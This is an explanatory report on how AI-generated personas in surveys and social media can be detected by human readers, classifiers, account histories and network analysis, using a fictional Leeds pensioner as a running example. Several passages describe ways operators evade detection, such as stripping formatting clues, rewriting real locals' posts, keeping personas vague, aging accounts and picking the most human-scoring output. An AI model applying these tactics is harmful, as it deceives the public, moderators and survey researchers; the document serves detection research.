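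The five effective tests check how a respondent operates the page or whether it can do things a person couldn't, not whether the persona is culturally plausible. Checks on the consistency of a life story can be much weaker. In a Californian health survey with 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one, *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* found that comparing the stated age with the year of birth caught only one fraudulent record in five.

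Cultural mismatches could also mislead an investigator about who is responsible. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that some apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who answered surveys for money. Their answers might fit an American persona badly because they were impostors, even if no AI model was involved.

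A real respondent can also be mistaken for a synthetic one. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish people who hand over a whole survey to a model from those who only use one to translate or polish an answer. On one page of a pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, so they may have used a model, though this doesn't prove it. Rilla and colleagues warn that help from a model can make answers more uniform and more Western. A genuine respondent in Dhaka who asks a chatbot to improve her English could therefore sound less Bangladeshi than she is.

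### Why typical answers are safe

A quality check on an individual tests whether a real person could have given these answers, so a typical answer always passes. In the fare example, one of the real bus users also answered 2, so only the absence of 1, 3 and 4 from the simulated answers reveals the simulation.

Flattening may even help a synthetic respondent pass survey checks. These checks look for people who contradict themselves or answer carelessly, and the synthetic respondents in Suchecki and Florès's study were closer to the expected answer than real people were. In the Prolific study, three chatbots that took the survey as a comparison outperformed people on nearly every quality measure. Stricter checks could therefore remove more people than agents.

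Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest looking at the population instead, because answers become more alike as the share of agents rises, even when each one looks normal. This works best when the share is large. Suppose that 52 of 1,600 respondents are agents whose answers have the right average but half the usual variance. They would lower the poll's variance by about 1.6%, well within the variation expected by chance. Agents can therefore change the leader in a close race without making the poll look unusually uniform.

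### What carries over to sockpuppets

An operator who generates personas of 300 Leeds residents may produce the same pattern, but doesn't have to imitate the whole city. People who comment on bus fares are not a random sample, so a moderator cannot know how varied they should be. Real campaigners also often share a background and repeat the same arguments.

The operator also chooses what the accounts believe. If all 300 oppose the fares, their agreement may come from an instruction like the one Westwood gave his agent, or from a genuine campaign that attracted like-minded people. Details that don't matter to the campaign are more useful evidence, such as whether implausibly many residents are retired school cooks with two grandchildren.

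Even then, the moderator needs enough accounts. If a numerical trait varies half as much among the fake residents as among real ones, a moderator using a standard statistical test would need roughly 40 accounts to detect the difference reliably. A survey organiser starts with a defined set of respondents, but a moderator has to find the group first. An operator who needs only ten accounts may never create enough for the test to be reliable.

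The cost of running AI personas protects surveys better than it protects public discussion. Someone who answers surveys for money has no reason to spend $6.23 to earn $1, but a lobbyist may have motives other than the payment. At that rate, 52 undetected respondents would cost about $324 to run, plus the cost of getting them into the panel. Comment sections seldom have hidden test questions or enrolment as strict as a good panel's.

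In one respect, though, a sockpuppet is more exposed to detection than a synthetic survey respondent. Most survey questions offer a few fixed answers, and usually only the organiser sees the replies. Anya would have to write in her own words for months where people from Leeds could read her, and any post could contain a mistake such as mentioning a metro, which Leeds doesn't have.

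## How well readers recognise generated personas

Anya's mistakes would expose her only if somebody in Leeds noticed them. The local readers who found so many errors in generated stories about India and Bangladesh had been asked to look for them. Someone reading a comment thread has not, and first has to suspect that the writer may not exist. Most experiments on whether readers can recognise generated writing use single texts, such as a tweet or a news article, rather than whole personas. Their results range from near-perfect scores to no better than chance.

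### What experts notice in a pair of texts

Some of the highest scores come from Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* They asked 19 people to tell human writing from the output of models such as GPT-4o in nine languages. All 19 were native speakers of the language they judged and worked or studied in language technology. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across about 8,800 examples from 16 datasets. The researchers wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so the figure isn't an estimate of how an ordinary reader would do.

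The average conceals large differences between kinds of text, as these examples show.

| Texts | Shown as | Annotators | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian crime news (GPT-4o) | Pairs | 1 | 100% |
| Chinese answers on a question-and-answer site (GPT-4o) | Pairs | 5 | 99.6% |
| Hindi news | Pairs | 1 | 85.2% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 1 | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 2 | 79.7% |
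| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 1 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | Single texts | 1 | 50.1% |

(For Japanese news, the paper gives 86.4% in one place and 62% in another. Only the lower figure produces the overall average of 87.6%.)

The researchers identified five signs of generated text from the annotators' comments, including a lack of regional, cultural and religious nuance in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese. Hindi journalists, for example, used idioms and words from Urdu that the generated articles lacked, and human-written Kazakh Wikipedia articles contained more details specific to Kazakhstan. Generated texts also had fewer names, dates and figures, varied less in length and mood, were more tidily formatted, and sometimes included words from the wrong language.

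The study doesn't measure how much the cultural sign contributed to the scores, and some of the best scores depended little on it. The Italian annotator recognised the larger models' articles after two or three examples, because the articles had the headline between double asterisks and always named the city first. In one set of Arabic news, the main clue was that GPT-4o divided its articles into short sections. An operator could remove such clues without knowing anything about Italy or Egypt. Average accuracy fell to 72.5% when the annotators rewrote the prompts to remove the signs they had noticed.

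### Why the Arabic tweets were so hard

The tweets are the closest of these texts to what a fake account would post. Wang and colleagues collected 300 real tweets in Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model write 300 each. One annotator, an undergraduate, saw the tweets one at a time and classified 50.1% correctly. Labelling every tweet as generated would have scored 67%, since two thirds of them were.

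The annotator judged 63% of GPT-4o's tweets to be human, compared with 64% of the real tweets. For Levantine Arabic, the figure for GPT-4o was 85%. The Qwen model's tweets were judged human less often, partly because the model mixed dialects and inserted foreign words.

Length is one likely reason. A tweet may contain only a remark about the weather, with no place name or custom that could be wrong, while a news article has room for dozens of such details, and a reader needs to notice only one that seems odd.

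Showing texts in pairs also makes the task easier. In the standard statistical model of such judgements, d is the distance between the average impressions that real and generated texts make on a reader, measured in standard deviations. If the reader has no bias towards either answer and sees both kinds equally often, the expected accuracies are

single text: Φ(d/2)  pair: Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reader who is right about 80% of single texts has a d of about 1.7 and should be right about 88% of pairs. Pairing does nothing when d is zero, which may be why it didn't help with Vietnamese Wikipedia. It also tells the reader that exactly one of the two texts is generated. A moderator looking at Anya's profile has no genuine Leeds pensioner beside it for comparison and doesn't know whether anything is wrong at all.

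The result comes from only one annotator, which limits what it can prove. With 900 tweets, the score is accurate to within about three percentage points for this annotator, but another might have done much better. Few people are native speakers of four Arabic dialects. The annotator accepted 71% of the generated Gulf tweets as human but only 44% of the generated Egyptian ones. A reader who knew Egyptian Arabic better than Gulf Arabic might well produce that pattern, but one person's answers can't establish the reason.

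### Ordinary readers and misplaced confidence

Readers without special training do much worse, even when comparing pairs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native speakers of Czech compared passages of about 100 words. One passage was the real continuation of a text, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation after reading the text's first 500 words. The researchers removed formatting marks, such as asterisks, that could have identified the model's passage. Participants who received no feedback chose correctly 55.4% of the time. Those who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% and improved as they went on.

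The group without feedback did worst when they were most confident, scoring below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. This seems to be partly because they expected human writing to be easier to read. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the passage they found easier was the human one. Feedback reduced this ratio to about three and a half. Moderators rarely get such feedback, because suspending an account may draw a protest whether its owner is real or generated.

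The gap between 55% and the experts' scores can't be due to native knowledge, since both groups had it. It may come from the experts' experience with models, the longer texts or the formatting clues. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer that supports the role of experience. People in that study who often used ChatGPT for writing recognised generated text almost perfectly, even after paraphrasing. A person from Bristol who uses chatbots every day might therefore suspect Anya sooner than someone from Leeds who rarely uses them, but be less able to say what was wrong with her description of Leeds.

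### When colloquial language misleads

Readers should be able to make more use of local knowledge in conversation, where they can ask questions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model known to have been used in any of these experiments. They expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in the country, had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in an earlier experiment of the same type.

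Each of the 36 judges sent written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT, and saw both answers side by side. ChatGPT had written its own instructions, which were to act as a Finn aged 18 to 35 and to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. The researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the person's. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT and three were undecided.

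That is no better than chance, although with so few judges a true accuracy of up to about two thirds would also fit the result. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average because they were answering somebody else's questions at the same time.

The judges explained their choice after every answer. The table groups these explanations and gives each group a score, which is the number of correct choices minus incorrect ones, divided by all choices, including undecided ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

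| What the judge relied on | Choices | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical presence in the world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Only the result for language is far from chance. In 23 cases, a judge explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and was right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Segersven and Henttonen give an example in which respondents were asked what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, and the judge wrongly chose it as human because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

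In earlier experiments, where people imitated other people, language was the most reliable clue. A human outsider usually learns the facts about a group before mastering its speech, so a wrong idiom is good evidence of an impostor. Readers who apply this experience to generated personas will mistake fluency in a group's speech for evidence of membership. The Black American raters who found generated tweets more dialectal than real ones may have experienced the same effect, though nobody asked them to pick out the human.

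Tests in English give similar results. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), judges in one online test most often cited linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%) as reasons for their decisions. In a later test by Jones and Bergen, which used five-minute conversations, GPT-4.5 passed as human in more than 70% of games when it had a persona, and failed without one. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, describes the persona as an introverted, nerdy college student who is into internet culture.

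These personas made few claims that a local could contradict. The Finnish one lived somewhere in Finland and knew about student and working life, and the American one could have lived in almost any college town. Anya, by contrast, claims a particular city, an old local family and a career in a school kitchen. The experiments therefore show that a model can pass in conversation as someone from the same country, but they don't test whether it could pass as someone from the same town.

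### Local readers and altered news

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, compared local readers with outsiders. They showed ten true South African news articles and ten false versions to 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries, including Germany, Bulgaria and Brazil. Participants rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The researchers measured how far the ratings were from the right answer, as a percentage of the largest possible error. The South Africans' error was 40% on true articles, compared with 52% for the outsiders. The South Africans did worse than the outsiders on false articles, with an error of 62% compared with 55%.

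Converting the errors back into average ratings suggests a simpler explanation than local knowledge helping with true news and hurting with false news.

| Readers | True articles | False articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the false articles slightly more believable than the true ones, so neither could tell them apart. The South Africans rated both kinds higher than the outsiders did, which reduced their error on true articles and increased it on false ones. Schlippe and colleagues also point to this higher trust. The South Africans mentioned personal knowledge of the topic more than twice as often as the outsiders, but just as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

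Local knowledge helped so little because of how the researchers made the false articles. GPT-4o received a real article, identified its main figure, suggested a false story about that person and rewrote the text in the same tone and at the same length. One article reported a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials. The false version kept the real names, offices and province, but invented a claim that the commissioner bore a grudge over a missed appointment. Nothing in it is culturally implausible. To reject it, a reader would have to know about the commissioner's career, which most South Africans presumably do not.

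The study therefore doesn't test whether locals would notice a mistaken reference to a metro in Leeds, but it does suggest how an operator could avoid that kind of error. The operator could have an account rewrite a real resident's comment about the number 49 bus, changing the opinion but keeping the local detail.

### Finding bots on a small social network

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for native speakers in a study of fake accounts rather than articles. Their paper, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built site with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted views on four subjects, including a US wealth tax and the government's handling of Covid-19. Only 86 people took an active part. Each day, participants could report accounts they believed to be bots.

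The study scores these reports with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of reported accounts that really are bots, with recall (R), the share of all bots that the reports include:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a site has 20 bots and a reader reports ten accounts, six of them correctly. Her precision is 0.6, her recall is 0.3 and her F1 is 0.4. F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a reader can't score well by reporting everybody or by reporting only one obvious case.

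The 49 native English speakers scored 0.516 and the 37 non-native speakers scored 0.153. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that language may not fully explain the gap, and that the native speakers may have known more about the American policies under discussion. That would mean local knowledge helped, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Other comparisons in the study make the size of the gap hard to trust. The 14 participants without a master's degree scored 0.542, and the 72 with one scored 0.068, a difference that education alone is unlikely to cause. The scores also can't be simple averages over participants, because the split by language would then imply an average of 0.36 for all 86 people, and the split by education an average of 0.15. The participants also came from Mechanical Turk, the platform with the highest failure rate in the tests for AI respondents, so some may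 have misstated their education or paid little attention.

The bots weren't imitating a culture. The researchers trained the program controlling them by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for gaining followers and shifting opinions and penalised it when detection software suspended an account. It learned when to post, whom to follow, what to like and how positive a post should be. It received no reward for choosing a plausible name or getting bus routes right, so a reader who caught a bot had not necessarily noticed a cultural mismatch.

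Combining people's reports was more useful than relying on any one person. Bots made up 26% of all accounts, but 47% of those reported once and 63% of those reported twice. The weakness was coverage, because nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. People and software also tended to suspect different accounts. Adding human reports to the best combination of detection programs raised precision from 0.83 to 0.87 without lowering recall, and F1 from 0.745 to 0.761. (The study reports 0.801 for another method, but that method's own precision and recall give about 0.74.)

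### When local knowledge helps

Segersven and Henttonen explain that judges in imitation games identify an outsider when their ability to tell members from non-members exceeds the imitator's fluency. A local reader who knows a great deal may still fail to recognise a generated persona, because the text never touches on what they know or because the model gets it right.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by six models from news written by humans. Those who considered themselves experts in the subject judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, so self-assessed expertise accounted for about 12% of the variance in accuracy.

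Recognition also depends on the kind of knowledge being tested. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen summarise, a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. A former school cook could test Anya in a similar way by asking how her back felt after a shift or what the children left on their plates. Such questions may help less than expected, since judges in the Finnish study who relied on signs of physical presence did no better than chance. However, they made only 14 such choices, and the judges and respondents had a country in common, not a trade.

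Knowing the supposed person should help readers spot an imitation, but they can still be wrong. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitated one of the researchers. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the researcher and the system for up to ten minutes, and 13 correctly identified which was which. That is more than half, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out luck. The rules also made the system harder to identify, because the conversation had to be about an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper, and not about shared memories. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study in which imitations of a real person failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

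An invented pensioner has no acquaintances who could expose her, which makes a short exchange safer for her operator. Over months, the lack of acquaintances becomes a weakness. If Anya names the school where she worked, somebody who worked there may read the post and not remember her. A cautious operator would therefore leave out the school and have her say only that she "did dinners for thirty years".

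Reading more accounts together doesn't automatically make up for such vagueness. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real online group discussions from generated ones. They did better as the discussions grew to about eight posts, but their accuracy was close to chance at 16 posts, perhaps because they lost concentration. Someone reading the comments of 300 Leeds residents would have much more to read.

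Local knowledge therefore helps most when a persona makes specific claims and the reader checks them instead of judging how local the writing sounds.

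## What software can tell from a post, an account and a network

Software can compare thousands of posts and count features too rare or too dull for a reader to notice. A platform can run it on a single post, everything an account has published, or a group of accounts. Larger sets of posts contain more evidence, but interpreting it requires more assumptions about how real people behave.

Software that detects generated text can't determine whether the author exists. It would flag a post that a real woman in Dhaka had a chatbot translate, but not messages that a paid troll typed himself under a false name.

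### A single post

Software can often recognise a small model from one sentence. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would. Each prompt included a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from their earlier replies. For each combination of model and platform, the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated and human replies and tested it on new ones. Every classifier was at least 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

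A second classifier, which used only countable features, helped to explain the result. A toxicity score, which another program assigns for abusive language, was among the most useful features for nearly every model. The generated replies also differed from human ones in how often they used words for affection, optimism and positive emotion. These differences aren't cultural mismatches. Such a classifier might flag Anya because she is too polite about bus fares, but her claim to have taken a metro that doesn't exist wouldn't affect the result.

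Pagan and colleagues next tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding a description of the user to a bare request for a reply left detection accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Adding ten of the user's real replies as examples lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training had mixed effects. For models without instruction tuning, the best combinations lowered accuracy to 75–85%. Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a classifier scored as most human typically lowered it by another 5 to 10 points. The researchers summarise the final range as 70–80%.

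The failure of descriptions is a problem for anyone inventing a person, because they have only a description to give the model. Anya has no earlier posts for it to copy, although her operator could give it a real pensioner's posts.

The changes that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. Pagan and colleagues regard this trade-off as their most important finding. It matters a great deal to a researcher simulating a particular person's opinions, but hardly at all to a lobbyist inventing a persona, who has no real person's opinions to match.

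The study's claim that even the most advanced systems remain distinguishable goes further than its evidence. Eight of the nine models were small, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning made generated replies more like human ones, but still detectable. Neither result shows whether text from a leading model of late 2026 could be detected.

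The classifiers had also been trained on labelled output from the model they were trying to detect, which a moderator would not have. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram, cites a study in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet run by a language model. A general detector can still do well on longer posts. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), one such detector had an AUC of 0.967 for posts by GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.896 for posts by the newer GLM-5.2. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The study tested four models, which is too few to establish a trend.

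### The ceiling on accuracy

However good a detector is, the overlap between human and generated text limits its accuracy. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, TV. For any set of texts A, let M(A) be the probability that a generated text belongs to it, and H(A) the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce:

TV = max |M(A) − H(A)|

A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag. If half the texts are generated, its accuracy is the average of the share of generated texts it catches and the share of human texts it leaves alone:

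accuracy = ½M(A) + ½(1 − H(A)) = ½ + ½(M(A) − H(A)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy, and if it is zero, none can do better than chance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used TV to derive a similar limit on the AUC, and estimated that TV shrinks as models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection can work only until models come close enough to human writing.

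The inequality also gives a minimum TV from a detector's accuracy. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that if a detector has accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1. For the one-sentence replies, an accuracy of 85% implies a TV of at least 0.7, and 75% implies at least 0.5. These values are above the 0.2 to 0.4 that Garland quotes for longer passages by models of the GPT-3 generation. Both sets of figures can be right, because TV depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of text. A detector's failure is much weaker evidence that TV is low, because the detector may just be a bad one.

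The ceiling depends on how much text the detector examines at one time. For a collection of 200 posts, the relevant TV is the distance between human and generated collections of 200, which can be close to 1 even when single posts overlap heavily. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes this its main argument against pessimism about detection. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1 exponentially as the number of sentences grows. The number of sentences needed for reliable detection is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one sentence, so halving that distance quadruples the text required.

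Several posts from one account can provide much stronger evidence than a single post. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 75% of human posts and 75% of generated ones, and its errors are independent. Its majority verdict on nine posts from the same account will be right about 95% of the time.

### Many posts from one account

The same arithmetic works for a dialect feature such as negative concord, the use of multiple negatives in "I don't never have no problems". In the interviews analysed earlier, Dunlap and McCoy found it in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences by speakers of African American English and 23 of every 10,000 by GPT-4o-mini. At those rates, 200 sentences would contain, on average, about ten uses if they came from a speaker and 0.5 if they came from the model.

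Twenty sentences would not be enough to separate them, because at the average rate about 35% of speakers would not use the feature at all. With 200 sentences, a moderator could treat three uses or fewer as a sign that the model wrote them. If every sentence were independent and every speaker used the feature at the average rate, this rule would misjudge fewer than 1% of speakers and miss about 0.1% of generated accounts.

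A sentence with negative concord is about 23 times as likely to come from a speaker as from the model, while a sentence without it is about 1.05 times as likely to come from the model as from a speaker. One use cancels out roughly 60 sentences without one. But the small ratios multiply, so 200 sentences with no use would favour the model by about 25,000 to one.

That figure is unreliable for moderation because the gap nearly disappears in the tweets. People's rate there was 250 uses per 10,000 sentences and GPT-4o-mini's was 205, or 5.0 and 4.1 uses in 200 sentences. At these rates, keeping both kinds of error at 5% would take about 12,000 sentences, compared with fewer than 100 at the interview rates. Only the tweet prompt named the dialect, so one extra phrase from the operator may remove most of the evidence.

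People also switch styles. Suppose, realistically, that one in ten speakers writes online in standard English and uses negative concord as rarely as the model does. More posts won't help distinguish these people from the model, because they consistently avoid the feature. The odds in favour of the model therefore can't rise above ten to one, compared with 25,000 to one without this assumption, since a tenth of real speakers would produce the same history.

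Dunlap and McCoy checked how stable their human figures were by drawing ten random samples of 2,000 sentences from the interviews. The frequency of negative concord varied little between samples. But each sample mixed sentences from many speakers, so the check doesn't show how much speakers differ from one another, which a moderator needs to know to judge a single account.

Sentences in the same post are not independent either. They have the same topic and audience, and one double negative makes another more likely. A standard correction replaces the number of sentences n with an effective number:

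effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of sentences per post and ρ is the correlation between sentences in the same post. If the 200 sentences come from 20 posts of ten sentences each and ρ is 0.3, they contain about as much evidence as 54 independent sentences. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that the theory of pooling also covers dependent text. Dependence increases the amount of text a detector needs but doesn't make detection impossible.

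The best baseline would be the same person's earlier writing. Garland suggests that universities build a profile of each student from several pieces of work. A platform could similarly notice that an account's grammar has suddenly changed, which might mean that someone has stolen or bought the account. Comparing old and new posts wouldn't help with Anya, because a model wrote both her first post and her latest.

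### Profile and posting history

An account also has a creation date, followers and a record of activity, which an operator cannot change just by rewriting the posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used features such as account age, follower counts and the structure of the username reached an AUC of 0.977. A classifier that used the biography and a single post reached 0.830, and one that used all of these features reached 0.981. In a separate test, Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their links, hashtags and capital letters, and the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The other classifier's performance didn't change because it never used the posts.

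The high score is largely due to the accounts in the dataset, which date from about 2018. The bots were on average 2.7 years younger than the human accounts, and 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. It is much easier to tell a new bot from a verified celebrity than to tell Anya from another pensioner with 40 followers. An operator can also buy old accounts or leave new ones to age.

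*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines data from an account's profile, posting pattern and posts. The profile data include the account's age, biography, location, followers and settings. The posting pattern is a string of letters that records whether each successive post was original, a repost or a reply. A compression program shortens this string, and can shorten it more when the account repeats the same routine. Two existing detectors estimate how likely each post is to be generated. The complete system was tested on two newer datasets that contain accounts run by language models. It was 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23, which includes 1,140 real accounts that posted generated text, and 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24, which comes from a simulated network.

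The researchers also removed sources of data to see how much each one contributed.

| Data used | Accuracy, Fox8-23 | Accuracy, BotSim-24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three sources | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting pattern only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Wang and colleagues credit the system's success to the combination, but on both datasets the profile alone did at least as well as the combination. The posts alone gave about the same accuracy that Pagan and colleagues found for single replies after calibration, even though the detector could use an account's whole history. The 55% for the posting pattern in the simulated network is close to guessing.

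The profile may work well partly because of how other researchers assembled Fox8-23. Its human accounts come from four earlier collections, three of them labelled 2017, 2018 and 2019, while the bots come from a botnet described in 2023. The profile includes the creation date, and an account created in 2022 cannot belong to a collection made in 2018. A classifier could therefore separate many accounts by identifying their collection, without learning anything about bots. It is unknown whether this happened, but a platform would have to deal with real and fake accounts of all ages.

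Accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on another. In the same comparison, an older detector scored 96% on Fox8-23 and 63% on BotSim-24, and another fell from 90% to 49%. Language models have not been especially good detectors either. When La Gatta and colleagues gave small and medium-sized models examples of bots and humans and asked them to classify accounts, accuracy ranged from 67% to 81% on three older benchmarks. On the benchmark with the highest accuracy, the model missed more than half of the bots.

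### Names across a group

A moderator who has found 30 accounts posting against the bus fares can compare every account with every other, which gives 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so even a modest group offers many chances to find a match.

The table converts the collision rates measured in generated stories into expected matches and compares them with figures from two registers. The French figure is an upper limit, because no name in that register exceeds 0.7% of births. The Spanish figure counts only the five most common names, so it is a lower limit.

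| Source of the names | Chance that two people share a name | Expected matches among 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, plain prompt | 7.3% | 32 |
| Models, strict limit on repeats, full names | 0.4% | 2 |
| Models, strict limit on repeats, first names | 1.0% | 4 |
| French births, 2020 | at most 0.7% | at most 3 |
| Residents of Spain, all ages | at least 2% | at least 9 |

With the plain prompt, the excess of matches is obvious compared with either register. But an operator would normally use one model, and the models in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* varied widely, from a rate of 1.4% (six expected matches) to 18.8% (82). Six matches would be high for French toddlers but low for Spaniards. Under the strict limit, the names provide very little evidence.

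The pairs are not all independent. If eight of the 30 accounts are called Elara, they produce 28 matches, but all 28 result from the model's tendency to reuse one name. Real groups can produce the same pattern, because members of one parish, extended family or generation share names more often than strangers do. The right comparison for 30 retired women in Leeds would be a register of women born there in the 1960s, not one of newborns.

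Checking whether names repeat too often in a group of thirty accounts is a fair test only if the moderator chose them for some other reason, such as posting the same slogan. If the moderator picked them from a whole platform because several were called Elara, the repetition shows little, since a search through enough accounts will always find such a cluster.

### Links and coordination

*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) simulated fans and critics arguing about an imaginary song contest. Ng and Carley wrote 169 personas and had GPT-4.1 mini generate more. The final simulation had 45,745 accounts and 77,037 posts. They compared these accounts and posts with statistics from about 200 million X users, whom an earlier study had classified as people or bots.

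| Average per post | People on X | Bots on X | Simulated accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person pronouns | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| Expletives | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Positive words | 3.10 | 2.88 | 0.003 |
| Hashtags | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.93 |

On these measures, the existing bots resembled people far more than the simulated accounts did. A detector trained on existing bots could therefore miss the simulated accounts, and the detector that Ng and Carley tried gave them an average bot score of only 0.36 out of 1.

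Some of the differences come from the set-up, since the prompt asked for hashtags and a temperature of zero kept the output predictable. The figure for positive words is also hard to believe, because the simulation was partly meant to show fans praising their singer. Differences in how the two datasets were processed may partly explain it. Better prompts narrowed several gaps. Adding one example of an abusive post raised the average number of abusive terms from 0.001 to 0.10, between the human figure of 0.09 and the bots' 0.13, though expletives stayed well below the human level.

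The simulated network of replies and reposts was star-shaped, with distinct clusters, much like the network around a real political bot. A fixed rule, rather than the language model, determined the links, making each account interact mainly with certain others in its own camp. When the researchers let 30% of interactions go to a community leader and 10% to random accounts, the network looked more natural, although its measurements still differed from real ones. The network's shape therefore reflects the fixed rule, which an operator need not use. In the experiments described earlier, where models chose the friendships, the networks were too close-knit and often too divided by party.

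Investigators also look for coordination, such as many accounts posting the same text, sharing the same link or becoming active at the same moment. According to *TeleTwin*, language models have made the surface signs easy to avoid, because each account can word the message differently. Software can instead compare the meaning of posts, even across languages. The Telegram simulation is meant to test, among other things, how much coordination this detects. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without human direction.

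Coordination doesn't prove that the accounts are fake, as the same study points out. A union that asks its members to object to the fares on Monday morning will produce hundreds of similar posts within an hour. Coordination gives the moderator a good reason to examine a group of accounts. Their names, profiles and histories can then help show whether people run them.

### How many flagged accounts are fake

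A detector with impressive error rates can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 accounts, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real accounts. It therefore flags 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are fake. In general, the share is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

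where b is the base rate, or the share of fakes among the accounts checked, t is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate.

| Base rate | Fakes caught | False positives | Flagged accounts that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 1.8% | 36% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |

The first row is for a post classifier that correctly classifies 80% of human posts and 80% of generated posts. The third uses the results of *TRACE-Bot* on Fox8-23, where the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 real accounts. With so few errors, the true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.4%. The share of flags that are correct would be 67% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one.

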